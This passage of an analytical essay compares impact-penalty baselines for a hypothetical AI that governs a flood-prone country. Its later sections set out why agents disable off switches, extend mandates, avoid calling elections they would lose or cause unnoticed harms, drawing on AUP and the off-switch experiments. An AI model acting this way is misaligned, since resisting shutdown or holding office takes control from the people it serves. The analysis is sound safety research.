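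By 29 September the government had 46 services running again, including the main public portal and the post office's banking. Financial News (2025) reported that most systems were still down that day and that civil servants had to write work documents by hand. On 15 October, nearly three weeks after the fire, 309 of the 709 systems (43.6%) were back, including 77.5% of those in the top grade and 54.4% of those in the next (Asia Business Daily, *309 National Information Resources Service Systems Restored After Fire*). The last systems returned on 30 December, 95 days after the fire (Asia Business Daily, *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days*).

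The fire destroyed equipment, whereas an AI that takes the no-op could in principle resume at the next step, so the 95 days are weak evidence of how long a deliberate pause would last. The disruption was also milder than it would be in a country whose AI makes the decisions as well. These systems mostly held records and passed on requests, and the officials who made the decisions were still at work. The other country would lose its decision-making along with its records and requests.

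The government had graded its systems by importance beforehand and restored the top grades faster. Someone had therefore already asked what the country could do without, and for how long. A designer has to answer the same question before replacing the no-op with something safer.

### Following the road

Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the driving agent's baseline could be to follow the road. The imagined agent keeps steering but does nothing else, so the spilled coffee counts as an impact again. They add that such a baseline is hard to define without referring to a particular task. Lindner and colleagues would have experts design a policy the experts know to be safe, but warn that this takes a long time and isn't always feasible.

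For the pumps it is fairly easy. The engineers paint a mark at each station and write a rule that keeps the water below it. If both the baseline and the look-ahead follow this rule, the AI gets no penalty for pumping as usual. It gets an immediate penalty of 4.0 for stopping in year 11, and a penalty of 0.6 for the waste store wherever it puts it. This removes all the errors, but only for the pumps. Courts, schools and hospitals would each need their own rule, and it is much harder to say what the limit should be for a court.

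Such a rule gives up something the no-op was meant to provide. A commenter on Vika's post asked whether an impact measure should consider whether the baseline is good, since hitting a pedestrian is not what should happen. Vika answered that the baseline shows what happens by default and is used to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. Specifying what should happen usually takes human input about the particular environment, which impact measures are designed to avoid. Designers of an AI that runs the pumps have little choice but to provide that input, because the default is a flood.

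The painted mark also makes the engineers' view of how wet the land should be the permanent standard. If one district votes in year 16 to let its land return to marsh, the AI loses 0.5 for carrying out that decision.

When an unforeseen emergency goes beyond the rule, the baseline is no better than the no-op. Suppose that in year 15 a barge breaks the dike, and water runs from district to district through a railway tunnel. Blocking the tunnel would save three of the four districts, but the rule covers only the pumps, so in the baseline the pumps keep running and all four districts flood. The AI can then let all four flood without penalty under decrease-only counting, and under absolute counting it is penalised 1.8 for blocking the tunnel.

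### A simpler policy, trained

In the comments on Vika's post, Turner proposed training a "dumber" inaction policy and using it as the stepwise baseline. This policy would help capture what should normally happen, and AUP would then amount to improving on it. Because the policy is trained, nobody has to write it down as a rule, which makes this approach more practical for institutions whose work is hard to describe.

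For the pumps, designers could train a small program on the engineers' logs from years 0 to 10. Whoever selects the logs and decides when the program is good enough would then be specifying the baseline. In a country where the AI does most of the technical work, the AI could easily be the one making these choices.

The program would preserve the engineers' habits, including those they never defended in public. If they always served the richest district first when power was short, the program would too, and the AI could neglect the poorer districts as much as the engineers did without penalty. The starting-state baseline has a similar fault, but an objector could at least point to a law or a map, whereas a habit inside a trained program is harder to find.

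A simple policy will also make mistakes that the AI wouldn't. Suppose the program would lose one district in a very wet year 13, and the AI saves it. If look-ahead follows the program, absolute counting subtracts 0.8 for the rescue. Decrease-only counting doesn't, so it suits this kind of baseline better, but it brings back the weakness about shutdown.

When the barge hits the dike, the program has no example to follow. It might run the motors until they burn out or shut everything down, and nobody can predict which. Designers can test it on simulated storms, but they can't test it on the tunnel unless they think of the tunnel first. Overman and Bayati likewise assume a fallback action that is safe in every state when they prove the guarantee for their 2026 generalisation of AUP.

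### Standing rules

A government's existing rules and orders are something like a policy of following the road. The imagined AI could keep carrying them out without making new decisions, which is similar to how governments often define "no action" for their own regulations. It would pay pensions at the current rate and run each pump at its current setting.

A recent British case shows roughly what this would be like. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions announced on 27 November, in *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026), that it had taken some services offline as a precaution after a cyber incident, and that regular benefit and pension payments would go out as normal. Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026) reports that about 2.5 million payments a day were to continue, while 8.4 million people on Universal Credit, the main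 benefit for people on low incomes, couldn't reach their online accounts.

So the department had chosen to stop part of its work while payments continued, which is far better than a plain no-op. *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack*, guidance from the charity Citizens Advice, shows what was left frozen. It covers backdating new claims, reporting changes and avoiding sanctions while the systems were down. Standing rules keep paying someone whose claim is already in order, but they do nothing for someone who lost a job on Thursday, and they keep paying the old amount to someone whose circumstances have changed. If these rules were the baseline, the AI could ignore new claimants without penalty, because the imagined AI in that baseline ignores them too.

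Legislators might write the standing rules on the first day, but by year 12 the AI will have issued most of the orders in force, and so will have written much of its own baseline. Suppose it orders all four pumping stations to switch off in any storm above a certain height, to protect the motors, and the chance of such a storm is 1% a year. If the districts flood whenever that happens, look-ahead subtracts about 0.18 when the AI issues the order, a fair penalty for the risk. But if the storm comes in year 15, switching off is the default, so the AI gains nothing by keeping the pumps on, as in the open-door example. If the pumps switch off, the country loses four districts for six years, a loss of 2.4.

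Requiring the legislature to approve any order that counts towards the baseline would help with this, but it would do little about the barge. The standing rules have no provision for blocking tunnels and require the trains to run on time, so in the baseline the trains keep entering the tunnel as it fills.

### A person decides

The last replacement needs no rule. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* reports a 2021 proposal by Kosoy for a setting in which an agent can hand any decision to a human. The proposal judges the agent's performance against how well it would do if it handed over every decision. An impact penalty based on this idea would compare the AI's action with what a person would have done at that step.

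This replacement locks in less than the others, since people can change their minds. It is also the only one that might deal with the barge, because an engineer can think of blocking a tunnel without ever having read a rule about tunnels. But someone has to specify who the person is, and that choice matters as much as the wording of a rule, because a pump engineer, a minister and a resident of the lowest district might give different orders.

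The number of decisions is an obvious difficulty. Having a person approve each of those 2.5 million British payments, at a minute apiece, would take about 5,200 people an eight-hour day. The AI could instead predict what the person would decide, but then the penalty would depend on its prediction. If it forecasts that the engineers would lose two of the four districts, it can lose two itself without penalty under decrease-only counting. It may even make that forecast honestly, since people who haven't run the pumps for years may have forgotten how.

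Handing over control also takes time. A driver who has been reading for an hour and suddenly has to take the wheel on a bend may do no better than no driver at all. The engineer would have to wake up, find out what the barge has done and get to the tunnel before the water reaches it.

Auditors could check the forecasts by carrying out some of the handovers. For example, engineers could run one station for a day each month while the AI stands by, and the auditors could compare the results with the AI's predictions. A designer could also combine human operators with standing rules, depending on how fast harm arrives. The rules would hold the water level for the first few hours and keep pensions going for some weeks, while people took over new claims and anything else the rules didn't cover. How many hours the rules have to last depends on how far away the engineers live, and the AI has some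 influence over that because it approves the housing.

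## The AI that was never switched on: comparing with a society that took another path

Letting a person decide works as a baseline only while somebody still knows how to run the pumps. The never-activated baseline avoids that difficulty because it uses a world where nobody switched the AI on, so the engineers kept working and trained their successors.

The idea goes back to the paper that Krakovna credits with first comparing an AI's effects with a world in which it does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, were thinking of a very powerful AI with a small task, such as filtering the spam from one email account. (Later papers date the work to 2017, when it went online.)

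### A signal through a cloud of gas

The comparison makes sense only if the AI had some chance of never starting. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore imagine a start signal that travels along a wire and through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. $X$ is the event that the signal gets through, and $\neg X$ is the event that the gas blocks it. The AI then maximises

$$U = u - \mu R$$

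Here $u$ is success at the task, $R$ is the difference between the world given $X$ and the world given $\neg X$, and $\mu$ is the scale factor. They cap $u$ at a level the AI can easily get close to and leave $R$ uncapped, so that success can never make up for an enormous impact.

The failure can be as unlikely as the designers want, because a conditional probability describes only what the world would be like if the event happened. A failure with a one-in-a-billion chance defines the baseline just as well as one with a one-in-two chance.

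An idle AI differs from one that was never switched on because it still holds office. In the lowland country the AI runs the coast from year 0, so under the inaction baseline the human coast office has closed and nobody tends the floodgates. If nobody had switched the AI on, the coast office would still be open. People who believe an AI is in charge may also wait for its permission to build, or decide not to learn a trade they expect it to take over.

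Armstrong and Levinstein suggest keeping such effects out of the comparison by sealing the AI in a box so that people can't see whether it is on. Its decisions are then the only source of visible impact. Nobody could do this with a governing AI, because it corresponds with the people it governs. Armstrong and Levinstein also worry that the news that even a modest AI had done anything might affect economic policy and the future of AI development. There might then be no safe value of $\mu$, because the AI would have to either do nothing or have a large impact, and this is close to certain for an AI that governs a country.

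### When people try again

A further problem, described in a footnote in the paper, is that if the signal failed against such odds, people would doubt their estimates and would probably just try again. Suppose the lowland country's signal fails on a Monday, and technicians repair the wire and start the AI on Wednesday. The baseline is then a country with the same AI, started two days late. If that AI would ruin the river farmland either way, the farmland is lost in both worlds, so the penalty for ruining it is close to zero.

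The footnote points to a forum post, *humans get different counterfactuals*, which proposes two stages. The first stage blocks the signal 1% of the time, and the second blocks it with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$. People can't tell which stage blocked the signal, so they assume it was the first, and they are right with probability about $1 - 100\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the second stage is responsible for only about 1 in 10,000 blocked signals. The AI defines its baseline as the world where the second stage blocks the signal, but the people in that world act as if the first stage had blocked it. They would also have planned for a blocked signal, since a 1% chance is worth planning for, and could have committed themselves not to try again immediately.

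A short commitment may be enough for a small experiment, but a baseline that runs to year 20 needs a twenty-year commitment, binding on legislatures that had no part in making it. The country would also have to accept a real 1% chance that a cloud of gas would cause it to cancel its largest public programme.

Even if the country never switched this AI on, it might buy another. Arbital describes two AIs with the same task, each ready to take over if the other fails. Each calculates that the other would have done almost the same work without it, so each counts its own impact as almost nothing, however much the two change together. Designers could rule this out by defining the baseline as a country with no AI of any kind. By year 20, though, there might be no such country left to observe, and forecasts about the baseline would have little evidence to draw on.

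### Apricots or biscuits

If two worlds differ only in whether a signal got through, nearly everything about them will soon be different. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. Partly because the AI serves apricots instead of biscuits, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins. The effect is large, but Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count it, because many minor things could have swung such a close election.

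They respond by comparing what someone could have predicted beforehand. Suppose Alice had a 50% chance of winning without the AI and a 50.01% chance after the AI serves apricots. If the measure compares one real history with one imagined history, the winners differ about half the time, whatever the AI serves. If it compares the probabilities, the difference is 0.0001.

Most later methods compare single histories. Lindner and colleagues explain that where small changes grow, these methods give every action a large penalty, even ordinary ones such as moving about. The AI then does nothing unless the scale factor is very small, and a factor that small barely restrains it, because the measure doesn't distinguish serious harm from the usual chaos. Better prediction makes this worse, since the AI foresees more of what each action will change. Arbital adds that once every action has the maximum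 penalty, the AI gets no further penalty for deliberately sending a hurricane somewhere. Lindner and colleagues also recommend comparing probabilities, but in 2021 they knew of no working method that did.

The other half of Armstrong and Levinstein's answer is to ignore fine detail. They describe each world by a list of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same values count as the same world. If $V_w$ is the list of values in world $w$, one possible penalty is

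$$R = \max_w \bigl|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\bigr|$$

The variables are meant to make it hard for an AI to gain great power without disturbing some of them, and this may take billions of variables. They needn't matter in themselves, and nobody has to measure them, because the AI uses its own estimates. Lindner and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem, because chaos can affect coarse variables too, as it does in the weather, and an advanced AI might replace the designers' variables with its own.

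A governing AI poses a more basic problem for the method. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude variables that depend too directly on whether the AI is on. The AI's own electricity use is unsuitable, but a whole county's would do if the AI's share were too small to distinguish from normal variation. When an AI runs the hospitals, the power stations and the tax office, few official figures would qualify. Armstrong and Levinstein also say that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set the variables to any values it wanted, so the method has to catch it before it makes sweeping changes. A governing AI has much of that control from its first day, because people gave it the job.

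The formula also approaches its maximum quickly. Suppose the variables are the lowland country's ten options. The harbour town almost certainly exists in year 20 with the AI and almost certainly doesn't without it. The combination that actually occurs therefore has a probability near 1 given $X$ and near 0 given $\neg X$, so $R$ is already close to its maximum of 1. If the AI then also lets the farmland dry out, $R$ hardly changes. The lowland country's penalty avoids this by adding up the differences option by option.

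Another of their ideas would help the harbour town. Suppose people want stock-market advice from an AI, and promise to announce in a year that the advice was good if their fortune has grown tenfold. The AI compares two worlds in which that announcement is made. In one, the AI was on. In the other, it was off and a random message picked the stock. For the sea wall, the comparison would be with a country that had no AI but whose harbour town survived, perhaps because the storm turned north. The town then survives in both worlds, and its university may too, so the AI loses its motive to let the town drown.

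Armstrong and Levinstein want the lucky result to be reasonably likely, so that the comparison world is fairly ordinary. A single rescue might meet this condition. But if a government wants to exempt twenty results, each with an independent 50% chance of happening without the AI, the chance that all twenty happen is about one in a million. A country where they all did would be a strange baseline for measuring the AI's other effects.

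### Year 20

None of these papers compares whole countries, so the calculation below is an inference from their definitions. At the end of year 20, the lowland country still has eight of its ten options. The fishing villages are empty, and nobody knows how to run public services without the AI.

If the AI stopped today, the pumps would stop too, and the four lowland districts would flood. The country would be left with the harbour town behind its wall, the river farmland and the two upland districts.

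The never-activated world needs more assumptions. Suppose the villagers leave just as they did under the AI, and the human coast office is still arguing about a sea wall when the storm destroys the harbour town in year 3. The engineers keep the pumps going, but the pumps are old by year 11. In each of the ten years from then on, there is a 2% chance of a flood that destroys all four lowland districts. The country also has its farmland, its two upland districts and people who can run public services, so the expected number of options is

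$$4 + 4 \times 0.98^{10} \approx 7.3$$

| | Options in year 20 | Benefit of having the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI governs | 8 | |
| The AI stops today | 4 | 4 |
| Nobody ever switched the AI on | 7.3 | 0.7 |

Both figures are correct. The country would lose four options if the AI stopped, and it has gained 0.7 of an option by putting the AI in charge. A minister who uses the first figure to defend the original decision makes its benefit look more than five times as large as it was.

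The 0.7 is an average of two outcomes. There is an 82% chance that the engineers would have got through the ten years without a flood, in which case both countries have eight options and the AI has brought no net gain. In the other 18% of cases, the gain is four options.

The totals also don't show that one country has a harbour town while the other has people who can run its services. A penalty that compares each option's probability captures this difference. Under absolute counting, the AI's penalty for year 20 is 0.27: 0.1 for the town, 0.1 for the lost ability and 0.07 for making the lowland districts safer. Under decrease-only counting, the penalty is 0.1, for the lost ability. The stepwise baseline doesn't count that loss in year 20, because people would be just as unable to run the services if the AI did nothing that year.

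The harbour town is missing from the never-activated baseline, as it is from the inaction baseline, so the AI still has a motive to undo its rescue of the town unless the designers exempt that rescue.

### Skills that people lose without noticing

Much of the benefit of 4 arises because nobody can take over the pumps. Suppose the AI had kept a crew of engineers practised at running them, and enough officials to run everything else. The country would then have nine options in year 20. If the AI stopped, the crew would take over with the same 2% risk of a flood, and the country would expect to keep 8.9. The benefit compared with stopping today falls from 4 to about 0.1, although the country is better off. Compared with never having switched the AI on, the benefit rises from 0.7 to 1.7. Judging an AI by what would happen if it stopped therefore makes it look more valuable when people are less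 able to manage without it.

How fast people lose such skills is partly an empirical question. The closest case to the lowland country is a Finnish IT firm that used software to automate its fixed-asset accounting for over a decade, then dropped it in 2015. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) found that the accountants had lost some of their expertise and had to relearn complicated procedures by hand. The loss hadn't been obvious while the software was running. The evidence comes from 18 interviews at a single firm, but few studies look at what happens after so many years of automation.

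Studies of AI cover much shorter periods. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) reports that experienced Polish doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics introduced an AI tool, and in 22.4% of unassisted colonoscopies in the three months after. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), found that only this study gave direct evidence of clinicians losing skills, and notes that the season or a different mix of patients could explain the drop.

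*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the tool, but after it was removed, neither they nor the more experienced doctors differed significantly from where they had started. Some of the less experienced doctors did only a few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

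*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) provides the best evidence of a causal effect. In randomised trials with 1,222 people, those who had used AI on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension later did worse without it and were more likely to give up.

Even if the Norwegian result is typical for doctors, it is weak evidence about a country after twenty years. Those doctors had learned to do colonoscopies before they got the tool, and they kept doing them. In the lowland country, someone who is 30 in year 20 was 10 when the AI took over the coast, and has never had a chance to learn how people ran it.

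### How far a country can fall

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* also describes a world without the AI, but uses it to judge how badly an AI has performed. Its first reference point is the baseline value, $V^{\emptyset}$, which is how good the future would be, by people's real preferences, if nobody deployed the AI. That future starts from the state of the world when the AI became available.

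An AI that does worse than this has done harm. But so has a robot that knocks over a vase, so the definition needs a second reference point to measure how bad the harm is. That is the orthogonal value, $V^{\perp}$, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. Formally, the simplest possible rule generates it, without using any information about their preferences. An AI's performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$, a number from 0 to 1, if

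$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

In the paper's grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An AI that achieves a value of 5.85 is catastrophic to degree 0.25, because it falls short of the baseline by a quarter of the difference between those two values.

The paper explains the idea with the computer game Minecraft, in which a player builds a city out of blocks. A very short program could fill the world with random blocks or with air, and either would leave no city. The orthogonal value is still far above the worst case. A designer with a phobia of spiders would prefer no city to one in which every building looks like a giant spider, but a short program is very unlikely to produce such a city. The definition reflects a worry about an AI that pursues something unrelated to human wishes, rather than one that sets out to thwart them.

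"Nobody deployed the AI" has a clear meaning in Minecraft, where the player goes on building alone. It is also clear in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), an earlier paper with a similar reference point called contemporary value. In one of its examples, an AI maintains the software of an energy grid. Contemporary value is the value of running the grid under current human-managed practices, and the utility company keeps that value if the AI does nothing. Even random actions by the AI would probably cause only small disruptions.

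After decades of AI rule, no human-managed practices remain, and random actions at the pumps would flood the lowlands. The definition still works mathematically, because it includes a rule for how the world changes from any state when nobody has deployed the agent. But someone has to decide what that rule means for the lowland country in year 20.

Suppose the country replaces its AI that year with a newer one, which goes wrong and leaves it with only three options. For simplicity, count options as value and set the orthogonal value at zero. The degree of catastrophe then depends on what the country would have had without the new AI:

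| What happens without the new AI | Baseline value | Degree of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The old AI keeps governing | 8 | 0.63 |
| The country has never had an AI | 7.3 | 0.59 |
| No AI governs from year 20 on | 4 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the loss of five of a country's eight options is scored as only a quarter of a catastrophe. The more the country depended on the old AI, the lower this row's baseline is, and the more damage a successor can do before it counts as severe under the definition. The baseline in the first row avoids this problem, but using it means treating whatever the old AI did as normal. The baseline in the middle row avoids both problems, but it depends on a history that nobody has observed.

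### A Britain that stayed in the EU

Economists estimate histories that didn't happen. Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, concluded that by the end of 2025 the UK's decision to leave the European Union had reduced its GDP by 6% to 8%. According to a column published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, one of their methods was to construct a Britain without Brexit from the records of 33 other advanced economies. The consensus forecast before the referendum was a long-run loss of 4%, which proved about right after five years but too optimistic after that.

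Not everyone accepts the higher figure. China Daily (2025) reported that the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, still put the loss at 4%. Even in a country with excellent statistics, serious estimates of the effect of a single decision still differ by up to a factor of two a decade later. An estimate for a governing AI would have to cover thousands of decisions over a longer period. It would also need comparable countries without such an AI, and there may not be any.

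The lowland country shows how such errors grow. Suppose the experts disagree about the engineers and put the yearly risk of a flood anywhere from 1% to 4%. After one year, their estimates of the number of options differ by only 0.12. After ten years, they range from 6.7 to 7.6, so the AI's estimated benefit ranges from 1.3 down to 0.4. This assumes that the experts have no stake in the answer.

A mistake about a single event can matter even more. If the coast office would have finished its sea wall before the storm in year 3, the expected number of options in the country where the AI was never switched on would be 8.3. The AI would then have left the country 0.3 options worse off, even though its actions over the twenty years would be the same. The records from year 0 might show what the office was planning, but no one can tell from them whether it would have finished in time.

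### People who would not exist

A governing AI decides which town gets a new school and how late the trains run, and so affects who meets whom and when they have children. Even a small delay before conception would generally produce a different child. After twenty years, nearly everyone under about 19 in the lowland country is someone who would never have been born if the AI had stayed off, and the country where it was never switched on has different young people instead. Philosophers call the moral puzzle this creates the non-identity problem.

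A deviation measure that tracked individuals would therefore be useless, because it would count almost a whole generation as deviations whatever the AI did. Coarse variables, such as the number of children or how many of them can read, avoid this because they don't depend on which children are born. The ten options work the same way. This is sensible for a penalty, but it treats people as interchangeable, and they would rightly resent being treated that way directly.

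The comparison is also less useful to some of the people who live under the AI. A 50-year-old pump engineer who lost a job in year 11 can ask what the last ten years would have been like without the AI, and a forecaster can attempt an answer. An 18-year-old who can't find anyone to teach pump engineering can't ask the same question, because without the AI they would not have been born. They can still complain that the country has lost a skill it could have kept. That complaint depends on whether the AI could have kept a few engineers in practice, not on who would have been born without it.

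## The off switch: whether the AI lets its mandate end

People who have kept their skills can run the pumps again only if the AI hands over control. If the lowland country voted to govern itself, the AI would lose its office and all the reward it could still earn there, so it would have a reason to resist even without an impact penalty. The choice of baseline can weaken or strengthen that reason.

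*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can disable its own off switch, and explains why an agent might resist shutdown even without a survival instinct. An agent can't achieve its objective once it is off, so staying on is part of almost any plan. Turner later proved that in a range of situations most reward functions have a best plan that avoids deactivation. *The Off-Switch Game* proposes a robot that is unsure what people want and treats their attempt to switch it off as evidence of what they want. An impact penalty doesn't require the AI to learn from that attempt, but it does rely on shutdown being what happens by default.

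### Two steps until shutdown

Turner introduced the standard test in a 2018 forum post, under the name TurnTrout, and both the AUP paper and the relative reachability paper use it. An agent on a small grid earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, but it shuts down after two steps unless it disables the off switch by touching it. A yellow light warns of the shutdown one step ahead. The agent can't reach the goal before the shutdown, so the best result is that it leaves the switch alone and doesn't finish its task.

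Turner and colleagues tried seven agents:

| Agent | Baseline | What it counts | Looks ahead | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | None | Nothing | – | Disables it |
| Full AUP | Stepwise | Gains and losses | Yes | Leaves it alone |
| AUP without look-ahead | Stepwise | Gains and losses | No | Disables it |
| Inaction variant | Inaction | Gains and losses | Yes | Leaves it alone |
| Starting-state variant | Starting state | Gains and losses | Yes | Disables it |
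| Decrease-only variant | Stepwise | Losses | Yes | Disables it |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Losses | Yes | Disables it |

Each penalised agent that failed lacked look-ahead, ignored gains, or used a baseline in which the shutdown never happens. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass as well if it counted gains and used the stepwise baseline.

Krakovna and colleagues confirmed part of that. With the inaction baseline, their agents left the off switch alone when penalized with the absolute versions of relative reachability and attainable utility, but disabled it with the decrease-only versions. The team had no stepwise results because their method of looking ahead assumed a deterministic world, and this one wasn't deterministic. None of their starting-state agents disabled the switch, although the one in the AUP paper did.

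### 250 against 249

The AUP paper's example of delayed effects helps with the disagreement. The agent's only auxiliary goal in the example is staying on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the off switch now is worth 250 and waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable it at the next step. With look-ahead, the idle agent stays idle, so it is on for two steps, worth about 2, and then off for good. The difference between disabling the switch and waiting therefore grows from 1 to 248.

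The following totals are inferred, because the experiment used thirty random goals instead of this one. AUP divides the penalty by what the agent could expect after waiting (249 here) and multiplies it by $\lambda$ (0.67). For disabling the switch, the agent then loses 0.003 without look-ahead and 0.67 with it. It loses another 0.67 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode.

$$\text{one step: } 1 - 0.67 - 0.003 \approx 0.33 \qquad\quad \text{look-ahead: } 1 - 0.67 - 0.67 = -0.34$$

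Doing nothing scores 0, so the first agent disables the switch and the second doesn't, as in the experiment. By the same arithmetic, even full AUP would disable it if $\lambda$ were below about 0.5. That matters because designers are supposed to lower the penalty until the agent becomes useful. In his AXRP interview, Turner expected competition between firms to push them to allow their systems too much impact.

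### Why the starting-state results conflict

Turner and colleagues give the same explanation for the starting-state failure as for the one-step failure. At the start, the agent can still disable the switch, so its abilities already include those of an agent that stays on, and disabling the switch hardly changes them. The starting-state agent left the switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1. In that range, finishing the task has negative value, so the agent probably had no reason to stay on.

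Krakovna and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty, keeping whichever scale factor scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent. In this world, an agent that gives up on its task gets the best score. Their tuning could therefore have selected a penalty so strong that the agent no longer pursued the goal, which would make the two results compatible.

The agents also differed. The AUP paper's starting-state agent planned ahead with a perfect model, whereas Krakovna and colleagues' agents learned by trial and error. Their starting-state penalty depended only on the current state, so it didn't reflect the coming shutdown, and the penalties stopped when shutdown ended the episode. Krakovna and colleagues suggest another reason, that disabling the switch is probably irreversible and so puts the starting state out of reach.

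Neither paper tests these explanations against each other. DeepMind's summary, *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, mentions the disagreement in brackets but doesn't explain it. Although it comes from a single small grid, the fixed-strength result seems the better guide for a governing AI, because an AI that is already governing has a penalty weak enough to let it do so.

### Measuring from what the AI can do now

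In the comments on Vika's post, a reader suggested comparing each possible next state with the present one, so that if a car were about to hit a pedestrian, the death would count as a large change. Turner liked the idea but said it gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. This puzzled the reader, to whom accepting shutdown seemed the least an agent could do. Turner replied that the baseline is then an agent that is on and can avoid shutdown, so accepting shutdown would be "heavily penalized".

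In the example, the agent can expect 250 because it can still disable the switch. Disabling it keeps the 250, while doing nothing loses nearly all of it, so a penalty meant to make the agent passive would push it to disable the switch.

An AI in office holds power both on its first day and in the present. If the deviation measure counts the AI's own abilities, a starting-state baseline therefore treats the end of its mandate as a large loss. This is an inference, and Krakovna and colleagues' results are some evidence against it.

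### What counting gains costs

Absolute counting penalises an escape from shutdown because it counts every gain in ability, whatever the gain is for. Krakovna objected in the comments on TurnTrout's post that penalising gains could "cripple" an agent by making it settle for worse solutions than safety required. In the lowland country, absolute counting penalised the sea wall and the pumps for the same reason that it would penalise the AI for refusing to leave office.

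A designer could penalize the AI only for increasing its own power or reducing what people can do. The AI could then keep the lowlands dry without a penalty and would still lose reward for extending its mandate. But helping people is hard to separate from gaining power in practice. Joining up the country's health records, for example, helps patients and also makes the AI more powerful.

### A mandate that expires and a vote that somebody has to call

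None of the experiments includes an election or a law, so the rest of this section is inference. In the grid, the shutdown happens without the agent's help. The same is true of a mandate with a fixed end date, but not of an election that the AI has to organise.

This example adds the AI's hold on office to the lowland country's ten options as an eleventh, also worth 0.1 a year. In one version of the country, the law ends the mandate after year 15. In the other, the mandate continues until the AI loses a vote that only it can call and that it knows it would lose. The penalties below cover only the eleventh option, in years 16 to 20, and assume that the AI forecasts them when it decides.

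| Baseline and counting | Mandate expires: AI leaves | Mandate expires: AI extends it | AI calls the vote and loses | AI doesn't call the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state, either way of counting | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Inaction or stepwise, absolute | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Inaction or stepwise, decrease-only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the AI's mandate has a fixed end date, the inaction and stepwise baselines favour letting it end, just as full AUP left the off switch alone in the grid, provided that the penalty counts gains as well as losses. If the AI has to call the vote itself, every baseline except the never-activated one favours keeping power. An idle AI wouldn't have called a vote, so calling one counts as impact. The never-activated baseline favours leaving in both versions because it compares the outcome with a world in which the AI never held office.

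A reader of Turner's post raised a similar case, in which humans are about to confine an agent to a box and the agent could seize control from them. Turner answered that seizing control brings the larger penalty, because the agent goes into the box by default. The same answer applies to a mandate that lapses unless people renew it in a vote counted by officials outside the AI's control, but not to a mandate that lasts until the AI ends it.

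Even with the fixed end date, the penalty for extending the mandate has to exceed the reward the AI gets by staying. The reward that stopped the AI from drowning the harbour town is 0.2 a year, or 1.0 over those five years. The penalty is only 0.5, so the AI extends its mandate. To prevent that, the eleventh item would need a weight of more than 0.2 a year, and more still if the AI were also rewarded for other lasting results.

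A defeated AI might also stay switched on, as an adviser or an archive. Krakovna and colleagues note that their results on absolute and decrease-only counting don't hold in an older test world, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. An AI that watches its successors govern is arguably closer to that stuck agent.

### The AI as incumbent

Election results are uncertain beforehand, and TurnTrout's post shows how an early version of AUP handles uncertainty about shutdown. In the post's example, the agent believes there is a 95% chance that a human will shut it down. If it stays on, it can fully achieve each of three auxiliary goals, so disabling the switch raises its expected achievement of each goal by 0.95. The post divides this by a unit of 0.5 to get a score of 1.9. The agent never takes an action that scores above 1, so it won't disable the switch. Switching itself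 off scores only 0.1, because it would give up just the 5% chance of staying on.

In a second case, the agent initially puts the probability of shutdown at only 0.1%, then sees the human getting the switch ready. It updates its forecast, which raises the penalty for disabling the switch to about 1.9, and it lets the shutdown go ahead. By analogy, an AI that had expected to win an election should accept a surprise defeat, as long as it updates its forecast as the votes are counted.

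But the same penalty applies to anything that changes the AI's chance of staying in office. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of winning re-election, and cleaning up the rivers would raise it to 60%. Under absolute counting with the stepwise baseline, five more years in office count as 0.5, so the clean-up adds 0.05 to any other penalty. An unpopular but necessary tax would also add a penalty, because it would lower the AI's chance of winning. Absolute counting would therefore discourage the AI from campaigning and from governing well enough for voters to notice.

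Turner saw an advantage in this, because an agent that avoids changing its chance of shutdown would try not to do things people disapprove of. The post adds that the agent would then cause small harms only if it was practically sure that nobody would find out. That might be a strong restraint on a robot in a laboratory, but an AI that runs the courts and keeps the public records could be sure much more often that its harms would go unnoticed.

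### Handing back the pumps

A gradual handover needs the AI's help for years. Suppose the mandate ends after year 15, and by then nobody knows how to run the pumps or the public services. The AI can spend years 13 to 15 training people. If it doesn't, the four lowland districts flood when it leaves and the country still can't run its own services. Training therefore makes a difference of five options for five years, or 2.5 in total. (This ignores the small risk of a flood under a human crew.)

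A plain no-op would flood the districts before the handover, so suppose the imagined AI instead keeps the water below the engineers' painted mark until its mandate ends. It trains nobody, because no rule requires it to. Under the stepwise baseline with absolute counting, training people incurs a penalty of 2.5. With decrease-only counting, there is no penalty for either training people or leaving them untrained.

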